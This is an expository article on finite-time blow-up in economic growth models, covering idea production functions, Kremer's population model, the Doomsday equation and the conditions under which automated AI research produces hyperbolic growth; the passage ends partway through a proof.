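# Automated research and finite-time blow-up in economic growth models

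## What finite-time blow-up means and which growth models can produce it

In economics, growth theory tries to explain why output per person rises over decades and centuries. Since about 1990, much of it has focused on technology, which economists treat as a stock of ideas that grows through research. In most of these models the researchers are human, but in practice AI systems are starting to do some of the research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists early cases in which AI systems found a faster way to multiply matrices, helped to write the code of new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. If machines eventually do all the research that improves machines, do the growth equations reach infinity at a finite date?

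Only some growth equations blow up in finite time, and changing an exponent by a tenth can be enough to change whether an equation does.

### Levels, growth rates and the blow-up date

Let A be the level of technology, using a measure such as output per unit of input for a whole economy or the work an AI system does per unit of computing power. dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time. The growth rate, g, is that amount divided by A, or (dA/dt)/A. If A rises from 100 to 102 in a year, dA/dt is about 2 and g is about 2%.

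A feedback loop exists when dA/dt depends on A itself. The simplest equation that covers the interesting cases is

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives g = cA^ε, and this form shows what ε does. With ε below zero, the growth rate falls as technology advances. With ε at zero, the growth rate is c forever, which is ordinary exponential growth. With ε above zero, the growth rate climbs as A climbs, without limit.

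To find the path of A over time, collect the terms in A on one side and integrate from the starting level A₀. The result is

A(t) = A₀(1 − εg₀t)^(−1/ε)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. (As ε goes to zero this turns into the familiar A₀e^(g₀t).) If ε is negative, the bracket gets larger with time and A rises as a power of t; ε = −1/2, for instance, gives quadratic growth. If ε is positive, the bracket shrinks, and it hits zero at

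T = 1/(εg₀).

Before that date A passes every finite level. This is finite-time blow-up, which mathematicians also call a singularity.

If a technology starts at a level of 1 and triples each year, so that g₀ is about 1.1, the three cases run as follows.

| ε | Level after 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.8 | 80 | 970 | none |
| 0 | 3.0 | 245 | 20,000 | none |
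| +0.1 | 3.2 | 2,900 | 10^20 | 9.1 years |

After one year, the three levels are within about 7% of the middle one. A forecaster with a year of slightly noisy data could not tell the three paths apart, even though one of them has no values beyond the ninth year.

With ε = +0.1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because each is shorter than the last. The first doubling takes a little over seven months and raises the growth rate by 7%, so the second takes only 93% as long as the first, the third 93% as long as the second, and so on. These times form a geometric series that adds up to 9.1 years. With ε = 0 every doubling takes seven and a half months, and with ε = −0.1 each takes 7% longer than the last, so in both cases the sum has no limit.

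Growth of the kind in the bottom row is hyperbolic. It follows dA/dt = cA^(1+ε) with ε above zero, and it always blows up. Super-exponential growth is a wider class that includes every path whose percentage growth rate keeps rising without limit. Ord shows that some of these paths stay finite at every date. "Explosive growth" is a different term, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use for a year in which gross world product exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. An economy that grew at a steady 35% a year forever would qualify but would never blow up. Conversely, an economy with ε = 0.1 that starts from 2% growth is on a hyperbolic path, but it would take 500 years to blow up, and its growth would seem normal for several generations.

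Taking such a model seriously doesn't require believing in infinite output, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in it. The usual view is that the equation stops matching reality before T, because A meets a ceiling or because some effect that was too small to matter at first comes to dominate. Exponential models also break down eventually. A rabbit population grows exponentially only until it runs out of grass, but the exponential is still the right description of the early years. In the example above, technology is doubling about every two days just before the ninth year, and the equation will surely have failed for physical reasons by then. A positive ε means that growth keeps speeding up over whatever range the equation holds. If that range covers several orders of magnitude, the consequences are large even though output never becomes infinite.

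### How output and ideas are produced

So where would ε come from? In growth models it comes out of two equations, one for goods and one for ideas. The first is the production function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. The exponent α is the capital share, and 1% more capital raises output by α%. A common benchmark for physical capital is about one third.

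The exponents on capital and labour add up to one because building a second identical factory and staffing it with identical workers would double output. The product doesn't have to be invented again for the second factory. Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of a design leaves just as much of it for everyone else. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) gives the example of a firm that makes disk drives. If the firm doubles its factories and workers, it makes twice as much storage. If it also doubles the engineering time behind the design, from 10,000 hours to 20,000, and gets a 30-megabyte drive instead of a 20-megabyte one, it makes three times as much. Inputs and ideas together therefore have increasing returns, which is why growth models built on ideas are prone to feedback.

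The second equation, the idea production function, describes research:

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

R is research effort, which we can treat for now as the number of researchers. δ is a constant that sets the scale, and it matters much less than the two exponents.

λ is the return to parallel effort, the percentage rise in the flow of new ideas from 1% more research effort at the same moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. It is probably lower, because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's results and get in one another's way. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of ideas by only 41%.

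β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares research to fishing in a pond with a limited stock, where the easy fish go first. There is a pull in the other direction too, because earlier discoveries make later researchers more productive, and the exponent on A nets the two effects out. (Jones and many others write that exponent as φ, so φ = 1 − β.)

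If β = 0, a fixed team of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is between 0 and 1, the team's absolute improvement grows each year, but the percentage improvement shrinks. The absolute improvement is constant at β = 1 and falls only when β is above 1. So ideas can be "getting harder to find", in the sense relevant to growth rates, even if each researcher adds more to technology than their predecessors did.

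Jones, who uses the equation, calls it elegant but says there is little reason to believe it is correct. Research productivity need not change smoothly as knowledge grows. One discovery can make many others possible, and progress in a field can stop, as it did with travel time between New York and San Francisco. A value of β that fits one period may therefore not fit the next.

From the two exponents comes the quantity that matters most for long-run growth. Divide the idea production function by A and the growth rate of technology is δR^λ A^(−β). For that rate to stay constant, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which means that λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. Hence

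growth rate of technology = (λ/β) × growth rate of research effort.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r. If research effort is permanently 1% higher, technology ends up r% higher in the long run. If r were 0.5, a research workforce growing at 4% a year would support technological growth of 2% a year. A path on which every variable grows at a constant rate is called a balanced growth path.

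### Steady growth with β at zero, and without it

Romer's model is the idea production function with β = 0 and λ = 1. The growth rate of technology is then δR, so a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth at a constant rate indefinitely. In this model, an engineer today is more productive than an equally schooled engineer of a century ago, in proportion to how much the stock of knowledge has grown since then.

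Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth in his model depends on that exact proportion, writing that it is "more like an assumption than a result" of the model. If the productivity of research rose less than in proportion to A, people would move from research into manufacturing, and growth would slow. He thought that whether research opportunities are running out was an empirical question that this kind of theory could not settle. He chose β = 0 partly for convenience and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that opportunities were running out.

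Five years later, Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the historical record contradicted the model. If growth is proportional to the number of researchers, it should speed up as their number rises. Jones's later chapter gives the figures. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, so steadily that a trend fitted to the data up to 1929 predicts modern incomes well. But the number of research scientists and engineers in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993. With β = 0 and λ = 1, the model implies that the growth rate should also have risen eightfold, to about 14% a year. Even with λ = 0.5, it should have nearly tripled, but it hardly changed.

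Jones repaired the model by letting β be greater than zero. Growth still comes from research, but its long-run rate is r times the growth rate of research effort and depends on nothing else in the research sector. If a government doubles the number of researchers once and for all, the growth rate in Romer's version, with λ = 1, doubles and stays doubled. In Jones's version, growth jumps at first, but as new ideas come in faster, the next ones get harder to find, and the growth rate falls back to where it was. The only lasting effect is that technology ends up higher than it would have been by a factor of 2^r (41% higher if r is 0.5).

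This makes long-run growth depend on a research workforce that keeps growing. A country can enlarge that workforce for a while by educating a larger share of its people and moving a larger share of them into research, but neither share can exceed 100%. Jones estimates that about 80% of American growth after the Second World War came from such one-off shifts and only about 20% from population growth in the countries that do the research. By this estimate, the steady growth since 1870 owes a good deal to the lucky timing of these shifts, and growth could slow considerably once they run out.

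The evidence against β = 0 is strong for the simple model but less informative about small positive values. Jones grants that it does not exclude φ = 0.95, which is β = 0.05 and, with λ = 1, implies r = 20. Other economists, among them Alwyn Young and Peter Howitt, kept β at zero and explained the missing acceleration differently. In their models a larger economy has more product lines, each with its own research team, so the total number of researchers can rise while the number per product stays flat. Jones objects that this works only if product lines multiply in exact proportion to population. If they multiply slightly more slowly, the unwanted acceleration returns, and if they multiply slightly faster, a larger share of people in research no longer raises growth permanently. The size of β in any given field has to be measured.

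### Why β = 0 is a knife edge

If the number of researchers is constant, the idea production function reduces to the equation at the start, with ε = −β. Each row of the table therefore describes a research economy with a fixed staff. In the top row, β is 0.1 and growth fades towards zero. In the middle row, β is 0 and growth is steady. In the bottom row, β is −0.1, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances, and the economy blows up without any automation. With a constant research staff, growth is steady only at the single point between fading growth and blow-up, which economists call a knife edge.

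The complaint goes back to the 1960s and is one reason early models of this type did not catch on. Jones points out that it applies more widely than the people who make it tend to admit, because any model with sustained exponential growth contains an equation in which a variable's rate of change is exactly proportional to the variable itself. This includes the older models, which assume without explanation that technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the economy. Jones advises putting the proportionality where it is most believable, and he puts it in population, because twice as many people have roughly twice as many children.

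This argument against β = 0 has limits. An exact value needs a justification, but the lack of one does not make nearby values wrong, and Ord notes that β = 0 seems improbable only if one has already assumed a power of A. How much the sign of β matters also depends on the speed of growth, which economists studying national economies had little reason to dwell on. For an economy that starts from 2% growth with a constant research staff, β = −0.05 puts blow-up 1,000 years away, while β = +0.05 makes the growth rate fall by half over the same period, so no one could tell the two cases apart within a lifetime. For a technology that triples each year, both times are 18 years.

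### What is needed for blow-up when ideas get harder to find

If β is zero or more, none of the models so far can blow up. With a fixed research staff, growth is exponential at best. With a research workforce that grows at a steady rate, β above zero gives a balanced growth path, and β = 0 gives a growth rate that itself rises exponentially, so growth is super-exponential but A is finite at every date. In all of these cases, R does not depend on A. When β is zero or more, A can reach infinity in finite time only if increases in A cause R to rise.

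The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of such a loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), before any of these models existed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that this machine could design better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

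Good's argument makes research effort depend on technology, but it has no premise about diminishing returns, or how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but the total improvement over the first machine never exceeds about 21%.

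Whether real research behaves like that depends on how much research effort better machines add compared with how much difficulty β adds. Trammell and Korinek (2023), who survey the models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, are much less certain than Good was. They find that machines able to do all the work of production would raise the growth rate dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. They conclude that automating research alone has more ambiguous effects, since it may accelerate growth and could also leave growth rates bounded.

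## Growth feedback without automated research, through population and through machines

### More people, more ideas, more food

For most of human history, better technology raised research effort because it fed more people, some of whom had ideas. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) models this loop without machines, and the simplest version of the model blows up in finite time.

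In the model, people produce output on a fixed amount of land:

Y = A P^(1−ν)

Income per person is AP^(−ν), where A is technology, P is population and ν is the share of land in production. It falls as P rises because more people share the same land. Kremer assumes, as Thomas Malthus did, that population grows when income is above a subsistence level and shrinks when it is below. If population adjusts quickly, income per person stays at subsistence and every gain in technology increases population instead. A 1% improvement in technology supports 1/ν% more people, which is 3% if ν is one third.

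For research, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. The growth rate of technology is then δP. This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0, and with the whole population as research staff. Since population grows 1/ν times as fast as technology,

growth rate of population = (δ/ν)P.

Doubling the population doubles the growth rate. Growth is therefore hyperbolic with ε = 1, and the time remaining until blow-up is one divided by the current growth rate.

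The result doesn't depend on β being zero. With the general idea production function, the growth rate of population is proportional to P^(λ−νβ), and the model blows up whenever r is greater than ν. Technology that is 1% better supports 1/ν% more people, who eventually raise technology by r/ν%, so the loop strength is r/ν. Because land's share, ν, is small, even quite low returns to research make this greater than 1. Kremer's rough calibration, which combines the population record with modern growth rates, has λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, so r is 2 and, with ν at one third, the loop strength is 6.

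Kremer tested the simple model on estimates of world population going back a million years. The table gives some of his figures, with growth rates for the period after each date. If the simple model were exact, the last column would be constant.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
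| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% | 9.9% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.54% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

Across Kremer's full series, an extra billion people is associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth, and population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The data from AD 1 onwards fit that slope fairly well, but the earlier data don't. Between 4000 BC and AD 1, population rose 24-fold, but the growth rate fell slightly. This mismatch has little effect on the regression's fit because the early growth rates are all so close to zero. Kremer finds some sign of a break around 200 BC, and suggests that the settlement of new land and biological evolution may have added to growth before then.

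In a rival explanation, technology speeds up by itself and population only follows. Kremer calculates that this would require β to be about −3. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so with β at −3 its growth rate would have risen eightfold, which it didn't.

Kremer also has evidence from geography. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. By 1500 these five places ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026, and the inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the chance of this exact order at 1 in 120 if population had no effect on technology. Five places is a small sample, though, and they differ in more than size. When Kremer sets his model's one free parameter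 to match the Old World, the model predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate.

### Putting a date on the singularity

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois had noticed the pattern long before. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that animals mostly compete with one another, but people can communicate and so act together against nature, which means that a larger population might grow faster. They let the growth rate depend on a power of population and chose the power that fitted best. The result, for the year t, was

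population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

In the notation used here, ε is about 1.01, almost exactly the value Kremer's simple model later predicted. The curve differs from the estimates by about 7% on average. It reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, with a stated uncertainty of five and a half years either way. The engineers added that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years and Charlemagne to within 300. Kremer presumes that the prediction of infinite population was a joke. In October 2026, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the date was a month away and the world's population was still finite.

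Kremer's slope, applied to the 5.3 billion people alive in 1990, also gives a blow-up date of about 2026. Both calculations rest largely on the same two thousand years of history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

*Superexponential* (Roodman 2020) fits a statistical model to gross world product since 10,000 BC, instead of to population. In the model, random shocks can push output up or down, so it gives a probability distribution for the blow-up date. The fitted model makes an explosion almost inevitable, with a median date of 2047. Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, a narrower spread than its randomness implies.

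*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) points out that in Roodman's data, the growth of world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the next took about five hundred. Many simple curves through those points reach 30% within a few decades. But Roodman also raises the possibility that growth has been exponential all along, with occasional jumps in its rate. If the agricultural and industrial revolutions were one-off jumps of that kind, the long record doesn't imply a date for explosive growth.

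### How the loop broke

The simple model assumes that population adjusts to technology at once. This can't remain true as growth speeds up, because people can only have children so fast. In Kremer's fuller model, technology eventually grows faster than population, and income per person starts to rise above subsistence. Higher income at first means more surviving children, but past a certain level the effect reverses and population growth falls, for reasons that include the rising value of parents' time and the spread of education. So in this model, accelerating growth itself ends the acceleration of population, without famine or a shortage of land. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) studies a related model in which living standards barely change for thousands of years and then rise dramatically in less than two centuries.

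Davidson dates the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates, to about 1880 in the richest economies. From then on, extra output there no longer produced extra people. Growth in income per person has not sped up since about 1900, as the models with β above zero predict once R no longer responds to A.

For the world as a whole, the break came later. Population growth peaked at 2.0% in the 1960s, within a decade of the *Doomsday* paper. By 1980 the fitted curve required 2.1%, but the actual rate was 1.8%. Yet Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, population was still ahead of the curve. Growth in the 1960s had been faster than the curve required, and the resulting lead took decades to disappear. Judged by total population, the forecast still looked accurate some twenty years after the mechanism behind it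 had failed. By the start of 2020, the formula gave 27 billion people, more than three times the real number.

A good fit to past data is evidence that every link in the feedback loop held while the data were accumulating, but not that the links will continue to hold. This limit also applies to Roodman's 2047 date, because the acceleration in his series comes mostly from centuries when more output meant more people. The date means little unless something takes over population's role in the loop. Davidson argues that AI could do so, since output would buy more AI systems and those systems would do the work, including finding new ideas. If he is right, history gives some indication of how strongly growth would respond once AI restored the loop, but very little indication of when that might happen.

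### Machines that do the work of production

Unlike people, machines can multiply as fast as investment allows. Suppose that machines take over production but people still do all the research, and that A either stays constant or rises at a rate that does not depend on the number of machines.

Economists usually describe automation with a task model, an approach that goes back to a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira. Producing output takes a large number of tasks. Machines can do a fraction f_Y of them, and people have to do the rest. If there is enough capital, firms use machines wherever they can, so each automated task gets K/f_Y of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1−f_Y) of labour. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, output is

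Y = A (K/f_Y)^(f_Y) (L/(1−f_Y))^(1−f_Y).

Apart from a constant, this is the previous section's production function with the capital share α equal to f_Y. Automating a task moves its weight from labour's exponent to capital's.

That shift makes growth more sensitive to technology. Better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes new capital, and the new capital raises output again. With a constant saving rate and a constant workforce, the long-run result is

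growth rate of output = (growth rate of technology) / (1 − f_Y).

If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the tasks, by 10% when they do 90%, and by 20% when they do 95%. Growth is still exponential in all three cases.

At f_Y = 1 labour drops out and the production function becomes

Y = AK.

A is now the amount a machine produces in a year, measured in machines. If the economy saves a fraction s of output and a fraction d of machines wears out each year, capital grows at the rate sA − d. If A is constant, so is the growth rate, and full automation of production therefore gives exponential growth without blow-up. For example, if a machine produces half its own value in a year, the saving rate is 30% and 5% of machines wear out each year, the economy grows at 10% a year forever.

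Growth could be much faster than that. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy with no technological progress, which can buy AI workers as well as ordinary capital. They put the cost of an AI that does one person's work at about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and a best guess at how much computation the human brain performs. They find that at that price, saving about 20% of output would be enough for growth above 30% a year. This assumes AI software as efficient as the brain, and the cost estimate is only as reliable as the guess about the brain's computation.

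If A rises by 2% a year because human researchers keep improving the machines, growth in the example above goes from 10% a year to 25% after 35 years, 55% after 70 and 115% after 105. It keeps rising without limit, and economists call this double-exponential growth because the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Output is still finite on every date, because the growth rate depends on A, and A does not depend on the number of machines. In a hyperbolic model, the growth rate rises as the growing quantity gets larger, and this model lacks that feedback.

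Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones drew this distinction in a 2019 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In what they call a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate increases without bound but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Fully automating production while technology improves steadily leads to a Type I explosion. People often call both types a "singularity", which makes some of the debate hard to follow.

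Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about how people trade present consumption against future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough as households get richer to prevent the acceleration. If machines can build more machines without human help, capital grows on its own, even if people are still needed to make consumer goods. Consumption then grows more slowly than capital, at capital's growth rate multiplied by the capital share in the consumer sector. This result relies on an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 in that sector. If the elasticity is lower, human labour holds consumption back.

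### When the pace of automation depends on the economy

So far, f_Y has been set by assumption. In reality, firms automate because it is profitable, and machines may help with the work of automating. This could plausibly add the missing feedback.

If the elasticity of substitution θ is below 1, as most evidence suggests, steady automation can produce steady growth. Each time machines take over a task, people can concentrate on the ones that remain. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the task model, automation therefore has the same effect as making workers more productive by a factor of (1−f_Y)^(−1/(1−θ)), where f_Y is the share of tasks automated, while spreading capital more thinly. If θ is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, effective labour grows by about 2% a year, and so does output if there is enough capital. This can continue forever, as f_Y approaches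 1 without reaching it.

The pace of automation can depend on the economy through wages. Suppose a robot that can do any job already exists but costs too much to use. If its cost stays fixed while technology and capital push wages up, it eventually becomes cheaper than labour. In Trammell and Korinek's example, with a capital share of one third, firms start to build robots once capital per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot that replaces one worker. From then on, additional capital can do whatever labour does, and the economy behaves much like Y = AK. Full automation can therefore arrive even if robots never improve. Growth is then exponential if A is constant and double-exponential if A keeps rising, with no finite-time blow-up in either case.

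Trammell and Korinek describe work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which f_Y reaches 1 at a finite date. If tasks become automatable faster than the economy can build machines to do them, people still do some tasks that machines could do. An extra machine can then replace a worker directly, and growth follows the Y = AK pattern even before every task can be automated.

Automating automation is a more promising candidate for blow-up, but it doesn't produce one if A is constant or rises at a steady rate. Suppose that capital does the work of automating new tasks, so that the share of remaining tasks automated each year rises with K. While labour is the scarce input, effective labour can follow a hyperbolic equation, which would reach infinity at a finite date if it continued to hold. But every automated task needs machines, and machines eventually become the scarce input. With θ below 1, output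 can't exceed AK multiplied by f_Y^(−1/(1−θ)). If machines do half the tasks and θ is 0.5, for instance, output is at most 4AK, and the multiple falls towards 1 as automation proceeds. If A is constant, the growth rate of capital therefore has a ceiling that doesn't depend on how fast tasks are being automated. If A rises at a steady rate, the ceiling rises with it but is finite at every date. Capital is then finite at every date too, and so is the pace of automation, which depends on capital. The share of tasks left to humans falls towards zero without reaching it.

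The same argument applies to any rule for the pace of automation in production, as long as A doesn't respond to it. Faster automation makes the Y = AK economy arrive sooner but doesn't change its long-run growth. Likewise, in Trammell and Korinek's summary of the models, automating production alone gives at most double-exponential growth, and hyperbolic growth appears only when research is automated too. A blow-up requires that adding machines also makes each machine more productive, as automated research would.

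### Is any of this visible in economic data?

William Nordhaus asked in a 2021 article whether the economy was approaching a singularity, and looked for signs that should appear beforehand. If machines were becoming good enough substitutes for people to drive growth by themselves, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour should be above 1. Economic growth should also be speeding up, the share of income going to the owners of capital should be rising, and information technology should make up a rapidly growing share of the capital stock.

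He found very little of this. According to Trammell and Korinek, his results show that capital and labour still complement each other, growth isn't rising, and information technology's share of capital isn't rising sharply. The capital share may have risen modestly, but other forces can easily explain that. One of the two has since extended the analysis to 2025 without changing the conclusions. There is also little evidence of an explosion under way in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, where machines that build machines would presumably show up first.

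These tests are good evidence that production wasn't already well on its way to the automated regime by 2025, but much weaker evidence about how far away that regime is. In the model with expensive robots, nobody builds one until the threshold is reached, so growth looks ordinary until then. In the model with steady automation, the capital share can stay constant as long as capital and effective labour grow at the same rate, even when machines do most of the tasks. Trammell and Korinek think an acceleration starting in research would give even less warning, because the theory predicts almost no sign of it in the usual economic indicators until it is close.

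## The blow-up condition when research is automated

In the last section's models, the economy could build as many machines as it could afford, but technology didn't depend on the number of machines, so no quantity became infinite in finite time. Automated research adds that dependence. The simplest case has a single feedback loop, in which AI software improves AI software.

### A single loop

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability, and suppose that AI systems do all the research that raises it. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is therefore

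R = CA

where C is the computing power that goes into research. Ord points out that Solomonoff in 1985 and Moravec around 2000 had already taken this step, in models where AI labour speeds up progress in chips. Substituting it into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C is fixed, this is dA/dt = cA^(1+ε) with ε = λ − β. A blows up in finite time if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1.

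Doubling A doubles research effort, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β. In terms of the loop strength r, a 1% gain in efficiency provides 1% more research effort, which in the long run raises efficiency by another r%. If r is 0.8, a 1% gain leads to a further 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on, for a total of 5% including the initial gain. If r is above 1, the sum has no limit.

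The blow-up date is

T = 1/((λ−β)g₀) = 1/(β(r−1)g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate when the loop starts. So r decides whether the model blows up, but the date also depends on how large λ and β are individually. Take software whose efficiency triples each year. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, r is 1.25 and blow-up comes after 9.1 years. With λ = 0.05 and β = 0.04, r is again 1.25, but blow-up takes 91 years. This matters because the data often reveal only the ratio. Trammell and Korinek note that the best-known estimates, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, can't show whether λ and β are both very low or both very high.

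In this model, A measures how cheaply AI systems work, not how intelligent they are, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also research how to make themselves more intelligent.

### Why full automation is not sufficient

In the single loop, machines already do all the research, and growth still blows up only if r is above 1. Full automation can make progress much faster without making it accelerate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after AI systems can do all AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would jump. It argues that progress would then keep speeding up only if the extra research from better AI outweighed the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

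Trammell and Korinek illustrate how large the jump could be, starting from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months. The 10 million figure depends heavily on the brain estimate, and most of those chips do other work.

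When r is below 1, a jump in the growth rate fades. Suppose efficiency is tripling each year when automation multiplies research effort by 100. If λ is 0.5, the growth rate rises tenfold. If β is 1, r is 0.5 and the growth rate starts to fall immediately. It returns to its old level after 1.6 years, by which time efficiency has risen 100-fold. That gain would have taken 4.2 years at the old rate, so the jump has brought progress forward by about two and a half years.

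If β is 0.6 instead, r is 0.83. Growth still fades, but it takes 8.2 years to return to the old rate, and by then efficiency has risen ten-billion-fold, if the equation holds that long. The model has no blow-up because r is below the threshold of 1, but the practical difference between values just below and just above that threshold may be small.

A loop with r below 1 also amplifies growth from other sources. If C grows at a steady rate, the long-run growth rate of A is r/(1−r) times that rate, whereas with human researchers it would be r times the growth rate of their number. Trammell and Korinek find the same pattern for the economy as a whole. With r at one third, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology by 50%, from a third of the population growth rate to half. In an economy with a constant population, growth would still fall toward zero.

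Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call the obstacle "search limits". They distinguish two reasons why research gets harder. One is the burden of knowledge, meaning that people have to learn ever more before they can contribute anything new. This burden comes from the limits of human minds, so an AI that could absorb far more of what is known might not face it. The other is the dwindling stock of easy ideas, which Jones has compared to the fish in a pond. They argue that replacing the fishermen with AI "would not change what is in the pond".

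Automation could thus lower β, although probably not to zero, and could also raise λ. Trammell and Korinek observe that extra spending on human research buys more separate brains, which communicate slowly, while extra spending on AI research can buy larger systems that work as a unit. Values of r measured on human researchers may therefore be too low for automated ones. No one has yet measured r for a field in which machines do all the research.

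Aghion and colleagues also model the sequence that many futurists describe, in which AI first improves its own intelligence and then transforms the physical economy. In their model, productivity at cognitive tasks follows the hyperbolic equation with exponent 1 + ω. In the notation of the single loop, ω is λ − β, so assuming that ω is positive means assuming that r is above 1. Productivity at physical tasks then rises at a rate proportional to a positive power of cognitive productivity, and they conclude that it must explode as well.

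That conclusion needs a stronger assumption. With capital and labour fixed, integrating the paper's equation shows that physical productivity becomes infinite only if this power is at least ω. If ω is 1 and the power is ½, physical productivity rises ever more steeply but is still finite when cognitive productivity reaches infinity. The paper also says that there are reasons to doubt these particular equations.

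### Adding capital to the loop

Research also needs chips, laboratories and electricity, and output pays for them. This creates a longer loop in which better technology raises output, part of the output becomes capital, and capital does research that improves technology further.

In the simplest version that Aghion and colleagues study, people make all the goods and machines do all the research, so Y = AL and dA/dt = KA^(1−β). With convenient units and no depreciation, technology grows at the rate K/A^β and capital at the rate A/K. The product of these rates is A^(1−β). They show that technology grows faster than capital in this model, so its growth rate exceeds the square root of that product, A^((1−β)/2). If β is below 1, technology grows at least hyperbolically and the economy blows up. Since λ is 1 here, the condition is again that r is above 1.

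Their more general version needs no complete automation anywhere:

Y = A^σ K^α L^(1−α)

dK/dt = sY − d·K

dA/dt = δK^f A^(1−β)

The exponent σ measures how strongly technology raises output, and s and d are the rates of saving and wear from the previous section. Machines do a share α of production tasks, which is also the exponent α, and a share f of research tasks. People do the rest, and their numbers are constant, so the constant δ includes the human researchers.

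To find the loop strength, follow a 1% improvement in technology through one full round. Through the reinvestment described in the last section, it eventually leaves the economy with σ/(1−α)% more capital. Each extra 1% of capital raises the flow of ideas by f%, which in the long run raises technology by f/β%. Multiplying the two steps gives

loop strength = σf / ((1−α)β).

The economy blows up in finite time if this quantity is above 1. At exactly 1 the economy settles into exponential growth, and below 1 technology grows only as a power of time.

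If α, f and β are all ½, the loop strength is 2σ, so blow-up requires σ above ½. With σ at 1, a 1% improvement in technology leads to 2% more capital, which raises the flow of ideas by 1% and eventually improves technology by 2%. The gain doubles with each round even though people still do half of the tasks in both sectors. With σ at 0.4, a 1% improvement leads to a 0.8% improvement in the next round, and the gains shrink toward zero.

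### The proof

The argument about rounds makes the condition plausible, but each step in it finishes before the next begins, while capital and technology actually grow at the same time. Both equations also contain powers, which makes them awkward to solve together. The proof has to show that the time needed to reach infinity is finite exactly when the loop strength is above 1.

It starts by replacing K and A with

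k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β.

These powers remove each variable from the right-hand side of its own equation, apart from the term for wear. Differentiating k gives (1−α)K^(−α) times dK/dt, and the factor K^(−α) cancels the K^α in the production function. In the same way, differentiating a gives βA^(β−1) times dA/dt, which cancels the A^(1−β) in the research equation. What remains is

dk/dt = c₁a^n − (1−α)d·k

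da/dt = c₂k^m

where n = σ/β and m = f/(1−α), and the constants c₁ and c₂ collect everything that doesn't change. The product mn is the loop strength.

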